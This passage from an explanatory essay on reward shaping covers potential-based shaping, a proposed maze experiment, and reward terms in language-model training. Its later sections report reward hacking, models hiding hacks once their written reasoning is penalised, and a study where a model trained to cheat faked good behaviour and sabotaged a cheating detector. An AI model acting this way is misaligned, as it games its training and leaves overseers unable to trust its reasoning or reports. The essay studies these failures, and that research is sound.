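Regret could also help a designer who has removed a bonus. If the agent still pursued the bonus's old target at the expense of the task, it would have high regret in mazes where that target and the task's goal lie in different directions. An adversary that could generate such mazes would add them to training, much as the distractor did in the calculation above.

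### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained matched agents with and without potential-based shaping and compared their goals out of distribution. Khabibullaev and Dandekar varied only the reward, but tested their agents on the training task. The bandit players played the same kinds of game in testing as in training. Brown and Young tested agents on new choices, but changed the whole goal between training stages.

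One could combine these designs. Suppose every training maze contains a red cross, which is the goal, and a blue ring a few squares away that has no effect on the task reward. A potential based on the distance to the ring would usually guide the agent towards the cross as well. In the test mazes, the cross and the ring would be far apart, and the researchers would record which one the agent reached first. They could compare four groups:

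| Added reward | Prediction with exact gradients |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| Change in a potential based on distance to the cross | Same as baseline |
| Change in a potential based on distance to the ring | Same as baseline |
| Direct bonus for being near the ring | May pursue the ring |

Shaping should help the two potential-based groups about equally during training, so any difference between them would probably come from the object that the potential tracks. The group with the direct bonus would show whether the test can detect a change in goals. If even those agents ignored the ring, similar results in the other groups would be weak evidence that potential-based shaping had left their goals unchanged.

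The researchers would need to choose the distance between the cross and the ring in training carefully. If the two are always next to each other, their potentials are almost the same, and tracking the ring does little to improve the critic's predictions. If they are far apart, the agent learns from the task reward that only the cross matters. The researchers could repeat the experiment with several distances.

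Researchers would also have to avoid mismatched discounts, non-zero final potentials and clipped rewards. To check the software, they could subtract the potential from the critic's output and reuse the random numbers from an unshaped run. The two runs should then produce the same network, apart from rounding errors.

Shaped agents may learn faster, so after a fixed number of steps, a difference in skill could look like a difference in goals. The researchers should also compare agents at the same success rate on the training task. They should report runs that never reach that rate, because leaving them out could hide an effect of shaping.

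If the groups differed, further runs could help identify the cause. Giving the policy and critic separate networks would show whether the effect depends on shared layers. Training both kinds of agent on the same stored experience, with an algorithm that can learn from it, would remove differences in exploration. Switching off the shaping halfway through training and testing the agents at intervals afterwards would show how long any preference for the ring lasts.

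The experiment would need many random seeds. Suppose 30% of the unshaped agents' test episodes end at the ring, compared with 40% for one of the shaped groups, and that the percentage within each group varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About 35 runs per group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the groups looked alike, it would take about 70 runs per group to narrow the 95% confidence interval for the difference to 5 points either way.

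## Language models: step rewards, brevity bonuses and penalties on written reasoning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it learns can affect its behaviour in almost any situation that people can describe to it, whereas the maze agents chose between a handful of coloured shapes. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, then usually to imitate good answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this last stage as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text. An episode is one complete answer, and nearly all training software sets γ to 1.

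For many tasks a program can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code on a set of tests. The reward then comes only at the end, as it did for the robot that had to reach its target. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, and a single 0 or 1 gives little information about which of them helped. Developers therefore add further terms to the reward. Yang and colleagues list rewards for length, format, style, grammar and progress from step to step, and warn that each one gives the model something new to exploit.

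### Which of these terms are potential-based

A language model never returns to an earlier state, because its state contains everything it has written. It therefore cannot enter a reward loop in the strict sense, but it can write many similar steps and collect a reward for each.

This also makes the condition of the 1999 theorem easy to check. For any added reward, let Φ of a piece of text be the total that the model has collected while writing it. There is only one way to arrive at a given text, so Φ depends on the state alone, and with γ = 1 each added reward is exactly a change in Φ. The remaining requirement is that the potential be zero at the end of the answer. If every complete answer to a prompt ends with the same total, subtracting that total from every potential makes the final one zero. If the totals differ, the added reward favours some answers over others. An added term therefore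 has the theorem's guarantee if its total is the same for every complete answer to a given prompt.

Most of the terms in use fail this test:

| Added term | What its total depends on | Potential-based, with zero at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the estimated chance of success, with a potential of zero at the end | The prompt only | Yes |
| Scores for reasoning steps, added up | How many steps there are and how they score | No |
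| Penalty for length | The number of tokens | No |
| Bonus for format | Whether the answer follows the format | No |
| Penalty on the wording of the reasoning | The words the model uses | No |

### Where the shaping cancels exactly

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), needs no critic. The model writes K answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's score R_i with the others:

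A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

It then makes every token of an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If potential-based shaping is added with a potential of zero at the end, the shaping rewards over a complete answer to prompt x telescope to −Φ(x). All K answers start from the same prompt, so their scores and the mean all fall by Φ(x), and the standard deviation stays the same. For example, if one of four answers is correct and Φ(x) is 0.4, the scores change from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, and their mean changes from 0.25 to −0.15. The correct answer is still 0.75 above the mean, and the others are still 0.25 below it.

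For the humanoid, shaping left the update unchanged only on average, and noise or a critic's errors could still make a shaped run differ from an unshaped one. Here, if the two runs use the same random numbers, they make identical updates and end with the same network, apart from rounding errors. The two models therefore also behave identically in situations that training never covered. This holds even for an absurd potential, but it also means that such shaping cannot speed up training.

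The cancellation requires the program to score each answer as a whole, without clipping, and to set the potential to zero even when an answer runs into the length limit. If the program gives each step its own credit, the potential can make a difference. Suppose Φ is the model's own chance of answering correctly, which is 0.4 at the start, 0.8 after a good first step and 0.1 after a bad one. Answer A begins well and then goes wrong. Answer B begins badly and recovers. There are several ways to give credit to their two steps:

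| Credit for a step | A, first | A, second | B, first | B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward for the whole answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped reward from this step to the end | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| This step's own change in the chance of success | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

The shaped credit is the task reward minus the potential just before the step. That potential cannot depend on the step, so the average update stays the same, although A's second step gets more of the blame than its first. Dividing the credits by a standard deviation would complicate this, because shaping can change their spread and therefore how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

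If Φ is the model's own chance of success, crediting each step only with its own change in Φ also gives the same update on average, even though A's first step gains credit despite the failed answer. The model succeeds 80% of the time after a good first step, so the average shaped credit for that step is 0.8 − 0.4, which equals its own change in Φ. This no longer holds when Φ is another model's chance of success.

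### Rewarding progress towards an answer

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make use of exactly this. They found that crediting steps with the model's own progress gives the same update as the outcome reward alone, since ordinary training already relies on the model's own advantages. They therefore measure progress with a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each step. If π is the model in training and μ the prover, the credit for a step a after text s is:

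Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

The first term is the model's own chance of success after the step. The second is the change in the prover's chance of success, weighted by α.

Setlur and colleagues' method lacks the guarantee of the 1999 theorem, although they cite the theorem and present the prover's success rate as a potential function. The method credits each step only for the prover's progress on that step, so the model can learn to prefer steps that help the prover more than they help the model. If the program instead added up the prover's progress over the rest of the answer, the sum would telescope to the final result minus a number fixed before the step. The update would then point in the same direction as with the outcome reward and be 1 + α times as large.

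The choice of prover matters a lot. The prover can be a model that gets K attempts and succeeds if any of them works, which raises its chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 10% chance and another with a 30% chance. With four attempts the chances become 34% and 76%, so the prover separates the steps better than the model does. With 32 attempts they become 97% and almost 100%, and the prover barely separates them. In tests where the small Gemma 2B model searched for answers without further training, four attempts worked best.

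Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on maths problems. Progress rewards raised test accuracy by over 7% compared with the outcome reward alone, and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the data. Earlier attempts with automatically produced step rewards had gained only 1 to 2%. The smaller prover worked better for both models. Both soon surpassed it, which makes it less likely that they were merely imitating it.

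When the researchers based the reward for each step on a strong prover's chance of success, rather than on the change in that chance, the models learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. Restating a problem doesn't change a strong prover's chance of success, whereas attempting a solution may introduce a mistake. As with the Atari agent and the ladder, the models were rewarded for being in a promising position.

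### Adding up the scores of steps

Many developers use a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step for correctness. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on human-labelled steps and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model, on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step scores in the usual way, the run collapsed at training step 25.

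Their explanation is that steps in which the model plans or restates the problem tend to score well, while steps that calculate something can be wrong. Suppose each planning step scores 0.5. An answer with three planning steps and three calculations that score 0.3, −0.6 and 0.2 totals 1.4. Stopping after the plan gives 1.5, and adding seven more planning steps gives 5. The trained model did learn to produce only thinking steps and no solution. Wang and colleagues likewise note that, in tasks that end, per-step bonuses in general can favour longer runs.

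Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that an answer is worth only as much as its worst step. These are the average scores on five maths tests, taken at the best checkpoint except for the summed version:

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed (after 80 steps) | about 30 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
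| Step scores, minimum, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The differences among the last three rows deserve some caution. The five scores behind the reported average of 49.3 average only 48.3, the same as for training on correct answers. Most of the last row's lead comes from a single test, where the score was 82.5 instead of 60. The harm from summing is much clearer, and it occurred even when models were also rewarded for correct answers. Models with step scores also learned faster, reaching a given accuracy on one test in about 30% of the training steps needed without them.

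Taking the minimum removes the gain from padding but still rewards stopping early. In the example, a plan without a solution scores 0.5, while a flawless solution whose weakest step scores 0.3 gets only 0.3. This may partly explain why training on step scores alone eventually failed with the minimum too. At around training step 270, the model began to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step independently of what follows, so it scored these empty remarks highly. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

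Another failure occurred in a version where the program compared answers by subtracting the group's average step score, b, from the score of every step. An answer with n steps then loses nb in total, so when b is positive the subtraction unintentionally penalizes answers with more steps. The model learned to put its whole answer into one enormous step.

### Length and format

Yang and colleagues describe three methods for getting shorter answers from a model. The first gives no reward to any answer over a length limit and tightens the limit as training goes on. The second puts a target length in the prompt. The third strengthens the length penalty while answers are too long and relaxes it afterwards.

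Step rewards, brevity bonuses and penalties on written reasoning can all change which answer is best. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A careful answer takes 8,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, while a quick one takes 1,000 tokens and is right half the time. With a penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, the careful answer earns 0.1 on average and the quick one earns 0.4. With a penalty of 0.01, the careful answer earns more, at 0.82 compared with 0.49.

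A small penalty can still have a large effect in a group comparison. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, and their length penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After the program subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the shortest answer has an advantage of 1.34 and the longest −1.34. Without any penalties, one correct answer among four would have an advantage of 1.73. Penalties that average a fortieth of the task reward can thus produce an update of nearly the same size, which trains the model to give shorter wrong answers.

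The same thing happens with format. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) considers a reward that is highest for a correct answer, lower for a wrong answer in the right format, and lowest for anything else. It finds that a model tends to exploit this reward on problems that are hard to solve but whose format is easy to follow. If no answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only by format.

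A discount factor below 1 would be a gentler way to favour brevity. With γ = 0.9999, a correct answer receives about 37% of the full reward if it is 10,000 tokens long and 90% if it is 1,000, while a wrong answer receives nothing at any length. Yang and colleagues note that hardly anyone has tried this with language models.

### A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, compared several added terms directly. They trained a small language model on computer security tasks that a program could check, in which the model acts in rounds and sees the result of each action before the next. The basic reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure. A round bonus added up to 1 to a success, and shrank as the model used more of its 20 rounds. A cost bonus added up to 0.1 for using less computing time. All four versions started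 from the same model and trained for 1,000 steps, and the researchers tested them on new tasks of the same kinds:

| Reward | Success on new tasks, selected checkpoint | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 90% | 75% |
| With cost bonus | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 87% | 79% |

The four versions performed similarly at their best. Later, success on new tasks fell for every version while success in training stayed high. Final success on new tasks was 8 points lower with the round bonus than without it, whether or not the cost bonus was present.

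The researchers chose the coefficients of the cost bonus and of a small penalty for invalid actions so that every success would earn more than every failure. Adding a large bonus, such as the one for rounds, can still change which strategy is optimal. Suppose a quick strategy succeeds 85% of the time in 4 rounds and a patient one succeeds 95% of the time in 16. With the round bonus, the quick strategy earns 1.38 on average and the patient one 1.09. With a bonus a tenth as large, the patient strategy earns more, 0.92 to 0.77.

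But trading reliability for speed should have lowered success in training too. Normann and colleagues suggest that the bonus rewarded a shortcut, in which agents often tried a familiar method in the first round before seeing any evidence that it would apply. This plausibly explains why they did worse on unfamiliar tasks. The evidence for the size of the effect is weaker, because each figure comes from 100 test runs. Either gap of 8 points could be due to chance, and the two together are only about two standard errors from zero. That calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, which could be large.

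### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of other models, to check for cheating. Yang and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who found that strong penalties for cheating revealed in the reasoning led models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking reasoning.

Google found a similar effect by accident, when a penalty for reward hacking also reached a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that the model's designers did not intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng,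 2026). Over a small training run that was not part of any product, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These last figures are shares of the hacks, not counts. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions did, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned openly fell by only about a tenth. The model's vocabulary would then have changed far more than how openly it mentioned hacks.

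In a comparable run where the process that gave the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from two small runs. The decline is also what one would expect, because hacking still earned the task reward while writing about it reduced the total, so the best policy was to hack without mentioning it. A potential-based penalty would have had to be offset by the end of the answer, and it would have had no effect on what the model learned from a group comparison.

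### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

The reward accounts for what the model learned in the Google run, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a case where it does not. The researchers taught a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that everything had passed.

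The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming rewards. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while wanting something else. When they gave it work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of runs. Training had not rewarded any of this behaviour. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which exploiting rewards also spread to sabotage and faking good behaviour.

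The researchers then kept the reward the same but added a line to the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable, or even to ask for it. They call this inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%.

The two models were trained with the same reward function and behaved similarly in training, yet they behaved very differently afterwards, so reward alone does not determine what a model learns. This goes beyond the theorem, which relates two different reward functions, R and R + F. However, the models' instructions differed, and instructions are part of the state, so the models were trained in different situations. Some of the improvement could come from a model learning to cheat only when the added line is present.

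MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest another explanation. In the model's pretraining text, people who cheat against the rules also tend to lie and do harm, so learning to cheat strengthens all three tendencies. If the instructions permit the cheating, it no longer signals bad character. This fits Turner's argument that training strengthens whatever tendencies led to the rewarded action, since a model can use the same trick out of obedience or dishonesty.

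### Habits and goals

One can describe all three results as learned habits or learned goals. A habit is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, regardless of the outcome. A model with a goal changes its actions when the situation changes, to reach the same outcome.

The security agents seem to act out of habit. Trying a familiar method immediately saved rounds in training but often wasted them on new tasks, where an agent that wanted to finish quickly would have had reason to examine the task first. Alternatively, the agents may have wanted to finish quickly but overestimated how often familiar methods would work. As with the bandit players, success rates can't distinguish a habit from a mistaken belief. A better test would be to tell the agents in advance that a familiar method will fail, because an agent that still tried it would be unlikely to be doing so to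 save rounds.

In the Google run, the model kept the behaviour that earned reward and dropped the behaviour that lost it. Ordinary training pressure explains this as well as a goal of concealment does, because the penalty made certain words less likely while the task reward kept the hacks. Even at the end, the model openly mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, which would be surprising if it were trying to hide them, though a longer run might have reduced that share further.

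The Anthropic model is the hardest case. A habit of ending test programs early cannot explain sabotage in a different task, and sabotaging a program that detects cheating is a sensible way to keep cheating. The model also described hidden aims in its reasoning. But helping strangers with harmful plans earns no reward on programming tests, so the pursuit of reward does not explain the whole pattern. After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. A model with one stable goal could behave this way if it were hiding the goal in conversation, but it would then have little reason to reveal it elsewhere.

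The model most likely acquired a disposition, wider than a habit but less consistent than a goal, that training on text had already prepared and the cheating brought out. For someone who relies on the model, the distinction may matter less than it seems, since a disposition to sabotage does damage with or without a plan. It matters more for the remedy. Further training in the situations where a habit appears can be enough to remove it, whereas a model with a hidden goal could get through the same training by behaving well until it ends.
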